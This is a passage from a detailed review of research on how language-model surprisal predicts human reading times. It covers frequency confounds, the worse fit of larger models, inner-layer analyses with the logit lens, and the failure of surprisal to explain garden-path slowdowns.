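Opedal, Chodroff and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Context in Reading Time Prediction*, argue that frequency also accounts for much of what researchers credit to surprisal. They start from pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which measures how much more likely a word is in its context than in general. On a logarithmic scale, it is a simple difference:

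PMI = rarity − surprisal

Any regression with rarity and surprisal can therefore be rewritten with rarity and PMI. With slopes of 2 milliseconds per bit of rarity and 3 per bit of surprisal, for example:

2 · rarity + 3 · surprisal = 5 · rarity − 3 · PMI

Both sides give the same prediction for every word, so reading times cannot distinguish between them. Yet one side describes readers as slowing down for improbable words, and the other as speeding up for words associated with the context. The slope for rarity also changes from 2 to 5, so how important frequency appears depends on which measure of context is used alongside it.

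Neither measure is about context alone. In the eleven-language data, surprisal and rarity correlate at 0.57, which means that rarity accounts for about a third of the variation in surprisal. Opedal and colleagues removed this shared part:

context-only surprisal = surprisal − *k* · rarity

Both variables are centred on their means, and *k* is the slope that best predicts surprisal from rarity. The team then calculated how much of the variance in gaze duration each predictor explained, averaging over every possible order of adding the predictors.

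Context-only surprisal explained much less than ordinary surprisal, and in every language except Korean it explained considerably less than either frequency or length. This method assigns the whole shared part to frequency, which may seem to favor frequency from the start. When Opedal and colleagues instead assigned the shared part to surprisal, frequency still explained more in most languages. Unlike Wilcox and colleagues, they averaged only over the readers who had looked at the word. They corrected an earlier version of their analysis to remove the influence of skipping, and their conclusions stayed the same.

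The results on predictive power still hold, because the baseline already includes word frequency and Δ measures only what surprisal adds to it. Once frequency was in the regression, ordinary surprisal, PMI and context-only surprisal all predicted reading times about equally well. The argument does undermine the looser claim that predictability is the main factor in how long people look at a word, since length and frequency matter more in ordinary text.

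### The size of the effect

Readers reliably spend longer on words with higher surprisal. This holds across eye tracking, self-paced reading and the Maze task, and the size of the effect is similar in all eleven languages. The Spanish study *From Exposure to Expectation*, which used a different measure, found that each bit of surprisal added about 1.3% to total fixation time after controlling for word frequency and length.

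The predictive power of surprisal is also small. If the errors are roughly normal, a predictive power of Δ means that adding surprisal reduces the variance left unexplained by the baseline to about e^(−2Δ) of its original size. Wilcox and colleagues found values from 0.012 to 0.040 with mGPT, which correspond to reductions of between 2% and 8%. In the regressions of Opedal and colleagues, all the predictors together explained 25% to 45% of the variance, again leaving out Korean.

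Those percentages are for reading times averaged over dozens of people. Averaging removes most of the variation unrelated to the word, such as differences between readers, lapses of attention and where in the word the eye landed. The percentages are smaller for one person's look at one word. Suppose, for illustration, that single gaze durations have a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds and surprisal has one of 5 bits. At 3 milliseconds per bit, surprisal on its own would explain (3 × 5)² / 100², or about 2% of the variance. Excluding the part it shares with word rarity would leave about 1.5%.

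Surprisal theory allows for influences on reading other than predictability, so a small share of the variance does not count against it. A more serious problem is that the slope comes from ordinary text and may not hold elsewhere. For example, people slow down far more than the slope predicts at the word that resolves a garden-path sentence. Yoshida and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Staub for the argument that surprisal cannot explain this difficulty at all, though they think better probabilities might explain it.

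## Why larger models fit readers worse, and what their inner layers add

In 2018, language models were still worse than people at predicting the next word, so it was unclear how far researchers could trust surprisals computed from them. In *Predictive power of word surprisal for reading times is a linear function*, Goodkind and Bicknell (2018) checked whether the results changed as the models got better. They trained seven models on about 0.8 billion words of news text and used the models' surprisals to predict 289,726 gaze durations from the Dundee corpus. Four were n-gram models, and the fifth was an LSTM, a neural network that processes a text word by word and keeps a running summary of it. The other two averaged the LSTM's probabilities with those of the best n-gram model.

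| Model | Perplexity | Gain in log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| N-gram, one previous word | 291 | 151 |
| N-gram, two previous words | 191 | 218 |
| N-gram, three previous words | 172 | 224 |
| N-gram, four previous words | 169 | 228 |
| LSTM | 113 | 231 |
| LSTM and n-gram, equal weights | 76 | 280 |
| LSTM and n-gram, best weights | 73 | 284 |

The better a model predicted the text, the better its surprisal fit the data from readers. A straight line through the seven points accounts for 94% of the variation in fit. Seven points are not many, and the LSTM is a partial exception, since it predicted the text much better than any n-gram model but its surprisal fit the reader data hardly any better. But most studies over the next three years found the same trend, including some that used small transformers. It seemed reasonable to expect that surprisal would fit even better once models could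 predict text as well as people do.

### The reversal

In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2022) found that surprisal from larger models fitted human reading times worse. They tested 17 transformers from three families (GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT), with between 124 million and 66 billion parameters, the internal weights that training adjusts. They used each model's surprisal to predict self-paced reading times from the Natural Stories corpus and go-past durations from the Dundee corpus. A go-past duration runs from the first fixation on a word until the eyes move beyond it, including any rereading of earlier text.

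In all three families and on both datasets, the fit to readers worsened with every increase in model size. The larger models had lower perplexity, so within each family, better prediction of the text went with a worse fit to readers. The trend was significant in five of the six combinations of family and dataset. In *The Depth of a Prediction*, Riccio and Maturo (2026) later examined three families on eight English datasets and found that the benefit of surprisal shrank with model size in 18 of the 24 cases.

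The link between lower perplexity and worse fit is also weaker across model families. OPT models had lower perplexity than GPT-2 models of about the same size, but generally fitted reading times better. Low perplexity alone is therefore not enough to worsen the fit.

The old and new results are compatible. Oh and Linzen compared Pythia models of many sizes, each saved at several points in training, and found that fit first rose with prediction accuracy and then fell. An earlier study by Oh and Schuler had put the turning point at about two billion training tokens. Goodkind and Bicknell's models were trained on only 0.8 billion words, so their fit was still improving, while a fully trained Pythia model has processed 300 billion tokens and is well past the turning point.

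According to *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026), a study of Chinese reading that reviews this work, larger models still fit readers worse when researchers have carefully removed overlap with the test texts from the training data. This suggests that the decline is not explained by large models having already seen those texts.

To find the words responsible, Oh and Schuler compared each regression's errors across types of word. With surprisal from larger models, the regressions increasingly underestimated reading times for nouns and adjectives, and especially for names. They also overestimated the times for function words such as conjunctions and modal verbs. The overestimates are probably a side effect of the first error. A regression fits all the words with the same few coefficients, so if the surprisals of nouns are too low, its predictions for other words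 will be less accurate too.

### Superhuman memory

Oh and Linzen's explanation is that large models have become superhuman at predicting words, mainly because they remember too much of both the text they were trained on (long-term memory) and the text they are processing (short-term memory).

Their example for long-term memory is "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", followed by "Tupelo". Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a small model gives "Tupelo" a probability of 1/4096 (12 bits) and a large one gives it 1/4 (2 bits). At 3 milliseconds per bit, the large model's surprisal predicts 30 milliseconds less reading time. That may be right for readers who know where Presley was born, but many people never learned this or have forgotten it.

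An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of twelve, while Llama 3 was trained on up to 15 trillion, 150,000 times as many. Models can also memorise some passages after only a few exposures. Oh and Linzen suspect that the problem extends beyond facts to idioms and set phrases from dialects and registers that a given reader hardly knows.

The errors on names and the better fit of models trained on less text are both consistent with this account. Both are indirect evidence, because limiting the training data changes a model in many ways besides keeping facts out of it. A study by Škrjanec and Demberg comes closer to an experiment. They trained language models further on text from fields such as biology and physics. Some further training improved the predictions for readers with expertise in the field, but too much made them worse, as one would expect if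 the models had surpassed the experts.

The short-term memory argument is that people forget earlier words, while a transformer's access to them does not fade. In "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", readers struggle to work out that the rat ate the malt, and they slow down at the main verb, "ate", far more than model probabilities predict. People also sometimes accept "The keys on the table is rusty" because the nearby "table" interferes with their memory of "keys". Transformers make this kind of mistake much less often.

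If larger models fit readers worse because their memory is too good, weakening it should improve the fit. Several teams have changed the attention mechanism so that it favours recent words, and most report a better fit to reading times. But the evidence on shortening the context is mixed, since longer contexts worked best in most of Kajikawa and colleagues' English data and in the Spanish data of *From Exposure to Expectation*. These results don't refute the memory account, because forgetting gradually is different from losing everything beyond the last few words, but they do leave its claim about short-term memory less well supported than its claim about long-term memory.

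Oh and Linzen add that models may make sharper predictions than people even with the same knowledge. Training rewards a model only for the word that actually came next. A reader who doesn't know Presley's birthplace still expects a city, and may find any plausible city fairly easy to read. One remedy is to flatten the model's predictions by dividing all its scores by a number *T* greater than one, called the temperature, before converting them into probabilities:

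P(token *t*) = e^(*z*ₜ/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

This keeps the tokens in the same order but brings their probabilities closer together, and it has improved the fit to human data. The improvement is consistent with the model's predictions being too sharp, but it doesn't show where the sharpness comes from.

Oh and Linzen call the existing evidence for their hypothesis "observational and preliminary". Most of it comes from ordinary texts, which did not control for what readers knew or had to remember. They propose recording reading times for sentences about real people and places, then asking the same readers which of the facts they had already known. If the hypothesis is right, a large model's surprisal should fit reading times well where the reader knew the fact and badly where they did not.

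### A match with short word sequences

A competing explanation is that people normally read too fast to use much context. In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy argue that reading times mostly reflect how often short word sequences occur, and that models fit reading times best while their predictions still resemble counts of those sequences.

Their argument starts from timing. Readers typically spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, and they need at least 110 milliseconds to prepare the eye movement to the next. So readers must start preparing to leave a word within about 450 milliseconds of first looking at the previous one. At that point the brain is still producing the N400 to the previous word, and the later responses that researchers associate with fitting that word into the sentence have not begun. The expectations that affect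 the current word may therefore often depend on little more than which words came just before it.

To test the idea, Michaelov and Levy took copies of Pythia models saved throughout training. As models learn, their predictions tend to resemble first word frequencies, then counts of word pairs, and then counts of longer sequences. For each copy, the researchers measured how strongly its surprisal correlated with reading times in the Provo corpus and with surprisal from n-gram counts. Both correlations peaked at about the same point in training, near the two billion tokens at which Oh and Schuler had found the best fit.

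They then added two other model families and the reading times from the novel in GECO. Across the copies in each family, resemblance to word-pair counts correlated with fit to gaze duration at 0.967 to 0.993 in both datasets.

Those figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Copies from one training run change gradually and are far from independent, and any property of a model that rises and falls on the same schedule would produce a similar correlation. The analysis also uses plain correlations without baseline predictors, so word length could again account for part of the match. This cannot fully explain the reversal, because the same ranking appeared in the first report of it, which tested four sizes of GPT-2 with word frequency in the baseline. The best neural models also correlated slightly more strongly with reading times than the n-gram counts did. They may handle rare sequences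 better, or capture something else that affects reading, such as whether nearby words are related in meaning.

The two explanations overlap, because a model that has learned little beyond word pairs also has little knowledge of facts such as people's birthplaces. If larger models fit worse because they remember too much, a model with human-like memory and training should fit gaze durations well. But if early reading uses only shallow statistics, even a perfect copy of the reader's considered expectations would fit them badly. One finding favours the second explanation. Better models predict reading times worse but the N400 better, whereas superhuman knowledge should make both predictions worse.

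### Reading a prediction out of a middle layer

All of these studies took surprisal from a model's last layer. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues argue in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) that this is why large models look so unlike human readers.

The method they use is the logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. ("Logit" is the technical name for the score *z* that a model gives each token.) To compute these scores, a transformer rescales the hidden state from its last layer and multiplies it by a large matrix with one row per vocabulary entry. The logit lens applies the same final step to the hidden state from an earlier layer, skipping all the layers in between:

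P_ℓ(next token) = softmax(*W* · norm(*h*_ℓ))

Here *h*_ℓ is the hidden state at layer ℓ just before the token to be predicted, norm is the rescaling, *W* is the matrix, and softmax converts scores into probabilities. Each layer has its own surprisal for the word. In the Presley example, a large model's surprisal for "Tupelo" might be 12 bits at an early layer and 2 bits at the last one, so its early-layer surprisal could match an uninformed reader much as a small model's does.

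Nothing in training requires a middle layer to make sense when treated this way, and the results for the earliest layers can be unreliable. A refinement called the tuned lens therefore adds a learned adjustment for each layer:

P_ℓ(next token) = softmax(*W* · norm(*A*_ℓ*h*_ℓ + *b*_ℓ))

Researchers choose the matrix *A*_ℓ and the vector *b*_ℓ so that the result comes as close as possible to the model's final prediction on ordinary text. Neither lens uses human data.

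Kuribayashi and colleagues applied the logit lens to 30 models with up to 72 billion parameters and 80 layers, and the tuned lens to 14 of them. The table gives some of their logit-lens results as gains in log-likelihood, averaged over models and multiplied by 1,000. ZuCo consists of separate sentences that people read while researchers recorded their eye movements and EEG, and the UCL sentences come from novels.

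| Reading data | First fifth of layers | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dundee, gaze duration | 14.1 | 14.9 | 9.8 |
| ZuCo, gaze duration | 38.1 | 35.6 | 15.9 |
| Natural Stories, self-paced reading | 9.9 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| UCL, self-paced reading | 22.9 | 19.3 | 4.8 |
| Natural Stories, Maze | 1.2 | 5.7 | 23.8 |

In ordinary reading, the last layers usually fitted worst. On the Natural Stories self-paced reading data, the first layers fitted nearly four times as well as the last. When people read the same stories in the Maze task, later layers fitted better. The Maze task demands more attention to context, and difficulty with one word spills over less onto the next. Either difference could explain the result.

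When Kuribayashi and colleagues used each model's best layer instead of its last, larger models mostly fitted as well as smaller ones or better. The exception was again the Maze data from Natural Stories, where larger models still fitted worse. In a test of a multilingual model family on ten languages, including English, an inner layer fitted better than the last one in 43 of 50 cases, but larger models fitted better than smaller ones in only four languages. Among models trained only on German, the larger ones did fit better, so multilingual training may partly explain the mixed results.

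The improvement over the last layer was greatest for long and infrequent words, the same words on which Oh and Schuler had found that large models fit readers poorly. Kuribayashi and colleagues also found that surprisal from early layers resembles word-pair surprisal, and that the resemblance fades steadily with depth. This fits both earlier explanations fairly well. It also suggests a more modest reading of the title. A large model may be human-like internally only in the sense that its earlier layers produce a cruder prediction, which happens to resemble the reader's, before the last layer produces a superhuman one.

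### Choosing the best layer afterwards

Kuribayashi and colleagues picked the best layer separately for each dataset and, as Riccio and Maturo point out, measured its fit on the same data, so some of that layer's score is bound to be luck. Larger models usually have more layers, and therefore more chances for one to score well by luck. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers and the largest has 48.

If all the layers of a model were equally good and their scores differed only through independent random noise, the best of 12 layers would score on average about 1.6 standard deviations above the true value, and the best of 48 about 2.2. A larger model, with its additional layers, would therefore appear to fit better without being better. In practice, neighbouring layers give similar surprisals and therefore similar scores, which reduces this bias. But the bias always favours the larger model, as the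 claim does.

Kuribayashi and colleagues did check whether they had merely picked outliers. For each large model, they counted how many of its inner layers fitted better than the best last layer in the whole family, which usually belonged to a small model. The share was typically around 80%. Luck in picking one layer cannot produce that, so the evidence that last layers misrepresent large models is strong, at least for ordinary reading. (It isn't universal. On the Dundee data, no layer of the Pythia model with one billion parameters passed the test.)

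The claim that larger models fit as well or better is less well supported. The 80% figure comes from comparing the inner layers of large models with the last layers of small ones, although small models have inner layers too. Comparing each model's best layer is fairer in that respect, but choosing the best layer again lets chance inflate the fit. It is safe to conclude that large models contain layers that fit about as well as a small model does. To test whether larger models fit better, researchers would need to choose the layer on one part of the data and measure its fit on another.

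Riccio and Maturo chose layers this way, though for a different purpose. They wanted to know whether it matters where in the model a prediction settles. They define a word's resolution depth as the average position of the changes in its surprisal from layer to layer, weighted by their size:

*D* = Σᵢ *v*ᵢ |*s*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ₋₁| / Σᵢ |*s*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ₋₁|

Here *s*ᵢ is the surprisal at layer *i*, and *v*ᵢ is the position of the step between two layers, on a scale from 0 at the bottom of the model to 1 at the top. Take a made-up model with four layers and two words that both end at 5 bits:

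| Word | Surprisal from bottom to top, in bits | Resolution depth |
|---|---|---|
| Settles early | 12, 6, 5, 5, 5 | 0.16 |
| Settles late | 12, 12, 11, 10, 5 | 0.77 |

Across eight datasets and ten models, people spent longer on words that settled late, and on the words after them, than on equally surprising words that settled early. This held even when the baseline included the best single layer. But the gain on held-out data was only about 2% of what last-layer surprisal added to the basic predictors, and it varied a great deal. For GPT-2 it depended on the OneStop data, and for Pythia on Natural Stories. So the inner layers still seem to add something when the selection is done on separate data, but the contribution from how late a word settles is very small.

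### Early layers for easy text, late layers for hard syntax

If early layers match readers because both use little context, they should fail on sentences where distant words matter. Kuribayashi, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Alignment Between Language Model Layers and Human Sentence Processing*, tested this with pairs such as the following:

- "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm"
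- "The girl who was fed the lamb remained relatively calm"

Both sentences mean that somebody fed the girl some lamb. In the first, most readers initially assume the girl is doing the feeding, and they slow down at "remained", which rules this out. The study used 24 sentence pairs for each of five constructions and self-paced reading times from more than 2,000 people. The researchers fitted a regression to ordinary filler sentences from the same experiment, then used surprisal from each layer of 19 models to predict the slowdown.

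Early layers predicted almost no slowdown. They gave "remained" nearly the same surprisal in both versions, perhaps because "the lamb remained" is a fine sequence without the words before it. Later layers predicted a larger slowdown, but it was still too small in every layer of every model.

Another analysis tracked how predictive power changed from the first layer to the last. Later layers tended to fit better around the critical word in the harder sentences in 88 of the 95 combinations of model and construction. Elsewhere in those sentences, and in the easier versions, the trend was often flat or reversed. For the largest Pythia model and the construction above, the correlation between depth and predictive power was 0.88 near the critical word in the hard version and −0.83 at the same place in the easy one. This analysis uses the trend across all the layers, so a single layer that fits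 well by chance affects it much less.

Kuribayashi and colleagues relate the result to an older idea in psycholinguistics, that people usually read rather shallowly and process a sentence more thoroughly when something goes wrong. A transformer, however, runs every word through all its layers, whether the sentence is easy or hard, so it does not switch to deeper processing at "remained". The researchers introduce the switch when they choose which layer to compare with which words. If the best layer may change with the task and the sentence, some layer will nearly always fit reasonably well, so the account needs a rule for choosing the layer in advance.

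To try to get around this, they measured how much the prediction changes between the first layer and the last, since a large change might mark words that need more context. Adding such a measure to last-layer surprisal often improved the fit, but on its own it predicted slowdowns of less than 10 milliseconds, so it does not explain why these sentences are difficult.

### Whole hidden states against one number

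The logit lens still reduces each layer to a single number per word. In *Probing for Reading Times*, Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026) instead predicted reading times directly from the hidden states, fitting regressions to all 2,048 numbers per word at each of mGPT's 24 layers. They could penalise large weights to limit overfitting. They compared these predictions with those from ordinary surprisal on the English Provo corpus and on encyclopedia-style texts in English, Greek, Hebrew, Russian and Turkish.

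The table counts which of the two reduced the prediction error more, using the best layer for the hidden states.

| Measure | Hidden states better | Surprisal better |
|---|---|---|
| First fixation duration | 5 | 1 |
| Gaze duration | 2 | 4 |
| Total fixation duration | 2 | 4 |

In English, hidden states predicted first fixations and gaze durations better than surprisal did in both datasets, and the best layer was always among the first five. In the other languages, surprisal usually predicted gaze duration better. Many of the differences are small compared with their variation across the ten test sets, so individual comparisons deserve little weight.

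Overall, surprisal and hidden states each did better in nine comparisons. This is a good result for surprisal because it is a single number chosen in advance on theoretical grounds, while the hidden states provided 2,048 numbers from whichever of 24 layers did best. Tsipidi and colleagues also found that combining the two often did better than using hidden states alone, but it improved less consistently on surprisal alone.

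The success of early layers here means something different from their success under the logit lens. The logit lens uses the hidden state before the word appears to estimate how probable the word was. Tsipidi and colleagues used the hidden state of the word itself, which at early layers mostly reflects which word it is. That state could help explain first fixations without any prediction being involved, because it carries details about the word that length and frequency miss, such as its part of speech. When they applied the logit lens to mGPT, the later layers usually gave the best surprisals, the reverse of the pattern for hidden states.

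It is also unclear how much of the fit depends on what mGPT has learned. When Tsipidi and colleagues refitted their regressions after shuffling the reading times across words, the predictions got worse, so the hidden states carry relevant information. But they lacked the computing resources to repeat the analysis with an untrained copy of the model. That comparison matters because an untrained network also gives different words different vectors, which a regression can use to predict reading times. Riccio and Maturo cite a 2026 study by Lin and colleagues in which untrained networks reproduced much of the fit to reading times found with trained networks of the same size.

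## Sentences that surprisal cannot account for

The usual estimates of a few milliseconds of reading time per bit of surprisal come almost entirely from newspapers and novels, where most sentences are easy to read. Surprisal theory implies that the same rate applies to every sentence. Garden-path sentences are a good test of this because they slow readers down a great deal and the theory has a specific explanation for the slowdown.

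Most readers of "The suspect sent the file deserves further investigation" first assume that the suspect sent a file to somebody. The word "deserves" rules this out, so they have to reinterpret the sentence to mean that somebody sent the file to the suspect. The control sentence, "The suspect who was sent the file deserves further investigation", prevents the mistake by adding "who was". People read "deserves" and the next few words more slowly in the first version, a difference psycholinguists call a garden-path effect. The words compared are identical, so their length and frequency cannot explain the effect.

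An older family of theories holds that readers commit to one analysis, or a few, and have to repair it when it fails. This repair is called reanalysis. Surprisal theory does without it. Readers give every possible analysis some probability, and the effort comes from shifting probability between them. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that after "The suspect sent the file" a reader gives the correct analysis a probability of 1/100. Suppose also that "deserves" has a probability of 1/50 under the correct analysis and is impossible under the other one:

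garden-path version: −log₂(1/100 × 1/50) = 12.3 bits

control version: −log₂(1/50) = 5.6 bits

The 6.6-bit difference is the surprisal of the correct analysis. At 2 milliseconds per bit, it should slow the reader by about 13 milliseconds.

### Applying the slope to hard sentences

Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*, tested this prediction on 2,000 people. In a self-paced reading task, participants read garden-path sentences and controls mixed with ordinary sentences from the Provo corpus. The researchers used only the ordinary sentences to estimate how much reading time increases with surprisal. Each bit of GPT-2 surprisal added about 1.1 milliseconds to the reading time for the word itself and about the same for the next word. The researchers then used these estimates to predict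 the slowdown in the garden-path sentences.

Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, reduce the result for sentences like the one about the suspect to a line of arithmetic:

4 bits × 2 ms per bit = 8 ms

GPT-2's surprisal for the three critical words was roughly 4 bits higher in the garden-path version, and people took over 300 milliseconds longer to read them.

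The effect was largest on the word after the critical one. The table shows Huang and colleagues' results for that word in three kinds of garden-path sentence.

| Garden-path version | What the control adds | Observed slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| "The girl fed the lamb remained…" | "who was" | 202 ms |
| "When the girl attacked the lamb remained…" | a comma | 150 ms |
| "The girl found the lamb remained…" | "that" | 64 ms |

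GPT-2's surprisal predicted the direction of the effect correctly but not its size, which it put at 7 milliseconds for the first kind. It also did not reliably separate the three kinds, so it did not reproduce their ranking.

The same experiment included sentences with grammatical errors, such as "the doctors stops working". These slowed readers by 57 milliseconds, about seven times the predicted slowdown but much less than the harder garden-path sentences. If readers slowed down only because a word didn't fit, a grammatical error should slow them at least as much. Perhaps readers treat the error as a typo and move on, as Huang and colleagues suggest, whereas a garden-path sentence has a correct analysis to look for.

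Many readers never find the correct interpretation. Only 44% of participants correctly answered "Did the girl feed the lamb?", although they averaged 91% on questions about the ordinary sentences. The average slowdown therefore combines people who worked the sentence out with people who misunderstood it. Self-paced reading can't separate the two groups very well, and it also prevents people from looking back, as they normally would with a confusing sentence.

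### Moving on or turning back

Timkey and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 368 people as they read the same sentences. They used 409 sets of surprisal estimates to reduce the chance that a poor result was due to one model. The models included GPT-2, Pythia models saved at different stages of training, older recurrent networks, models with deliberately limited memory, and models that build explicit syntactic structures. As before, the researchers estimated the slopes on ordinary sentences.

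They divided the readings of each word by where the eyes went next, which gave four measures:

- **Forward reading time** is the time a reader first spends on a word before moving on to a later one.
- **Regressions out** is the share of readings in which the eyes instead jump back to an earlier word.
- **Regressive gaze duration** is the time spent on the word before such a backward jump.
- **Regressive go-past time** adds all the rereading that follows the backward jump, until the eyes move beyond the word.

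The table averages over the three kinds of garden-path sentence. The percentages are relative increases, so 100% means readers turned back twice as often as in the control.

| Measure | Word | Observed increase | Best model prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward reading time | Critical word | 17 ms | 12 ms |
| Forward reading time | Next word | 16 ms | 12 ms |
| Regressions out | Critical word | 92% | 8% |
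| Regressions out | Next word | 102% | 21% |
| Regressive go-past time | Critical word | 313 ms | 29 ms |
| Regressive go-past time | Next word | 584 ms | 29 ms |

GPT-2's surprisal predicted the extra time fairly well when readers kept going, but no model predicted it accurately when they turned back. Regressive gaze duration also rose by 51 milliseconds, while the best prediction was 6, so the readings that ended in a backward jump were already slower before the eyes moved.

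For relative clauses, surprisal again predicted the slowdown in forward reading better than the rise in regressions. People find "The bus driver who the kids followed" harder than "The bus driver who followed the kids". At the word "the" before "kids", forward reading time was 17 milliseconds longer in the harder version, and GPT-2 predicted 14. Regressions rose by 109%, but the highest predicted rise was 36%.

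The good match for forward reading time is less certain than the failure for rereading. The 17-millisecond estimate has an uncertainty range of 6 to 27, so a model could be off by a factor of two and still appear to match. In sentences like the one about the suspect, forward reading time on the word after "deserves" rose by 33 milliseconds, three times GPT-2's prediction. Grouping the readings by whether people kept going also introduces a selection effect, since some who kept going may already have had the right analysis in mind and others may not have noticed the problem.

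But the models often predicted larger effects on forward reading than on regressive gaze or go-past time, while readers showed the opposite pattern, so the match isn't simply due to forward effects being small.

Better language models don't seem to explain these sentences either. Models with more parameters and more training data predicted smaller garden-path effects, and the limited-memory models did about as badly as the rest. Timkey and colleagues also doubt that surprisal from inner layers would predict large enough effects, because early layers mainly improve the fit to early reading measures, and later layers should behave much like the final layer.

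### How many bits it would take

Timkey and colleagues calculated how surprising a word would have to be to produce this much rereading. They made generous assumptions, taking the top of the uncertainty range for the steepest slope in any model, 12.4 milliseconds per bit, and the low end of the observed effect on the next word, 419 milliseconds:

419 ms ÷ 12.4 ms per bit ≈ 34 bits

(In their results section, the low end is 441 milliseconds, which would require about 36 bits.) This is the difference needed between the garden-path version and its control. The made-up reader above would have to give the correct analysis a probability of about one in 17 billion.

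The highest surprisal that the model with this slope gave to any word in the experimental sentences was 25 bits. So even if a word had that surprisal in the garden-path version and were completely certain in the control, the prediction would be too low:

25 bits × 12.4 ms per bit = 310 ms

The calculation assumes that reading time rises linearly with surprisal. The evidence from ordinary text doesn't rule out a curve that gets steeper for very surprising words, so the researchers also ran a test that assumes no particular shape. They matched the critical words of the garden-path sentences with words in the ordinary sentences that had similar surprisal and a similar position. If reading time depends on surprisal alone, readers should spend about as long on one group as on the other.

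For words with a GPT-2 surprisal between 12 and 15 bits, regressive go-past time on the following word averaged 802 milliseconds in ordinary sentences and 1,840 in garden-path sentences. The gap persisted up to 20 bits, and differences in word length and frequency did not explain it. A curve relating surprisal to rereading time that was steep enough to fit the garden-path sentences would predict far too much rereading in the ordinary ones. The other model families gave similar results.

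So no increasing function of these models' surprisals can explain both kinds of sentence. Surprisal theory itself could still be right, because it is about the reader's probabilities. A reader might give "deserves" a much lower probability than GPT-2 does, while giving ordinary words similar probabilities.

### Fewer analyses in mind

One reason for such a difference could be that people consider fewer analyses at a time. A reader who has already dropped the correct analysis should find "deserves" nearly impossible, whereas a language model may still allow for it.

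Timkey, Dillon and Linzen tested this with recurrent neural network grammars, which predict both the next word and the structure of the sentence. They varied how many possible structures the model kept after each word, from one to 1,000. Keeping between two and ten produced larger garden-path effects than keeping hundreds, as the hypothesis predicts. Keeping only one produced the smallest effects, because the model then analysed even the control sentences badly. At every setting, though, the predicted slowdowns were far smaller than those of human readers.

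They also removed every correct analysis by hand, leaving the model only the garden-path analysis, under which the next word is ungrammatical. The predicted effect was still far too small, because even then the model didn't give that word a low enough probability. Limiting the model to fewer than about 25 analyses also made surprisal fit ordinary sentences less well.

Another possibility is that surprisal measures the wrong kind of surprise. It can be split into two parts:

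surprisal = change in beliefs about structure + remaining surprise at the particular word

"The dog chased the cat" and "The dog chased the table" have the same structure, so the surprisal of their last words differs mainly in the part that does not depend on structure. In *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026) propose that garden-path effects depend only on the structural part. They trained a parser to give a probability to each possible structure of the whole sentence, and measured how far these probabilities shifted when the critical word appeared.

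Of the measures they compared, only this one ranked the three kinds of garden-path sentence correctly by difficulty. It worked best in versions that gave more weight to changes among the most likely structures, which would make sense if readers keep only a few structures in mind. Like the other measures, though, it underpredicted the size of the effects, especially when the slopes were estimated from ordinary sentences. It was also no better than the alternatives at predicting which sentences of the same kind are harder.

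Models also underestimate slowdowns in sentences that don't lead readers into a wrong analysis. *STRUCTURALCOST* (Crabbé, 2026) measured self-paced reading times from 475 people on sentences with a long gap between the subject and its verb. People slowed down more at the main verb as the gap grew, particularly when it contained embedded clauses. N-gram models, transformers and other networks of various sizes predicted only part of this increase. Crabbé attributes the shortfall to the demands on working memory. If that is right, surprisal misses these demands as well as the effort of repairing a wrong analysis.

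### A model trained on the slowdowns

All these studies looked for a model whose surprisal already fit human reading times, whereas Yoshida and colleagues trained models to fit them. They further trained three sizes of GPT-2 on the self-paced reading times that Huang and colleagues had collected for garden-path sentences and controls. At each step, a regression converted the model's surprisals into predicted reading times, and training adjusted the model's weights to bring the predictions closer to the real times.

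In early trials, this allowed the model to inflate the predicted slowdown at the critical words by lowering the surprisal of ordinary words, which made the slope steeper. The researchers prevented this by penalising any large change in the slopes.

Each model was tested on sentences left out of its training, with different ambiguous verbs and different words in the critical region. For the smallest GPT-2, the share of the human slowdown that surprisal accounted for on the word after the critical one rose from 7% to 73% for sentences like "The girl fed the lamb remained", from 15% to 73% for the missing-comma sentences, and from 19% to 83% for the missing-"that" sentences. The predicted slowdowns for the three kinds were also in the right order.

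Training a model on one kind of garden-path sentence also improved its predictions for the other kinds. A model trained only on the "fed" kind predicted a slowdown of 51.5 milliseconds for the "found" kind, up from 9.6. The models trained on all three kinds fitted reading times for ordinary text better than before on all three datasets tested. They became worse at predicting text, and the smallest model's perplexity on the Natural Stories texts rose from 53 to 80. But their accuracy on a test of English grammar hardly changed.

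At least for self-paced reading, one set of word probabilities explains most garden-path effects, and it generalises to new words. This undermines an argument that had seemed fairly strong. Many researchers had taken the failure of every available model as evidence that no set of word probabilities could explain these effects.

But the original GPT-2's fit to reading times was informative because the model had not been trained on them. The new models were fitted to the same slowdowns that their surprisal was supposed to explain, so their surprisal is partly an estimate of reading time expressed in bits. The tests on new sentences show that the models learned a general pattern, perhaps that a verb which rules out the favoured analysis should get a very high surprisal. They don't show that readers have similar expectations.

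The surprisal differences are probably extreme. Going from 7% to 73% multiplies the predicted slowdown by about ten. If the slope stayed roughly the same, the surprisal difference must also have grown about tenfold, from a few bits to several dozen. A reader who has fully committed to the wrong analysis might find the next word that improbable. But theories of reanalysis describe the reader in much the same way, so the extra bits could equally well reflect the effort of repairing the analysis.

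### Whether the tuned model explains rereading

Yoshida and colleagues used only self-paced reading, in which nobody can look back, so their result doesn't directly address the measures on which surprisal failed most clearly. There is also reason to doubt that the method would carry over. On ordinary sentences, Timkey and colleagues found slopes of similar size for forward reading time and regressive go-past time. Suppose that training made the surprisal differences ten times larger and left those slopes unchanged:

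| Measure | Observed | Best prediction now | With ten times the bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward reading time, critical word | 17 ms | 12 ms | 120 ms |
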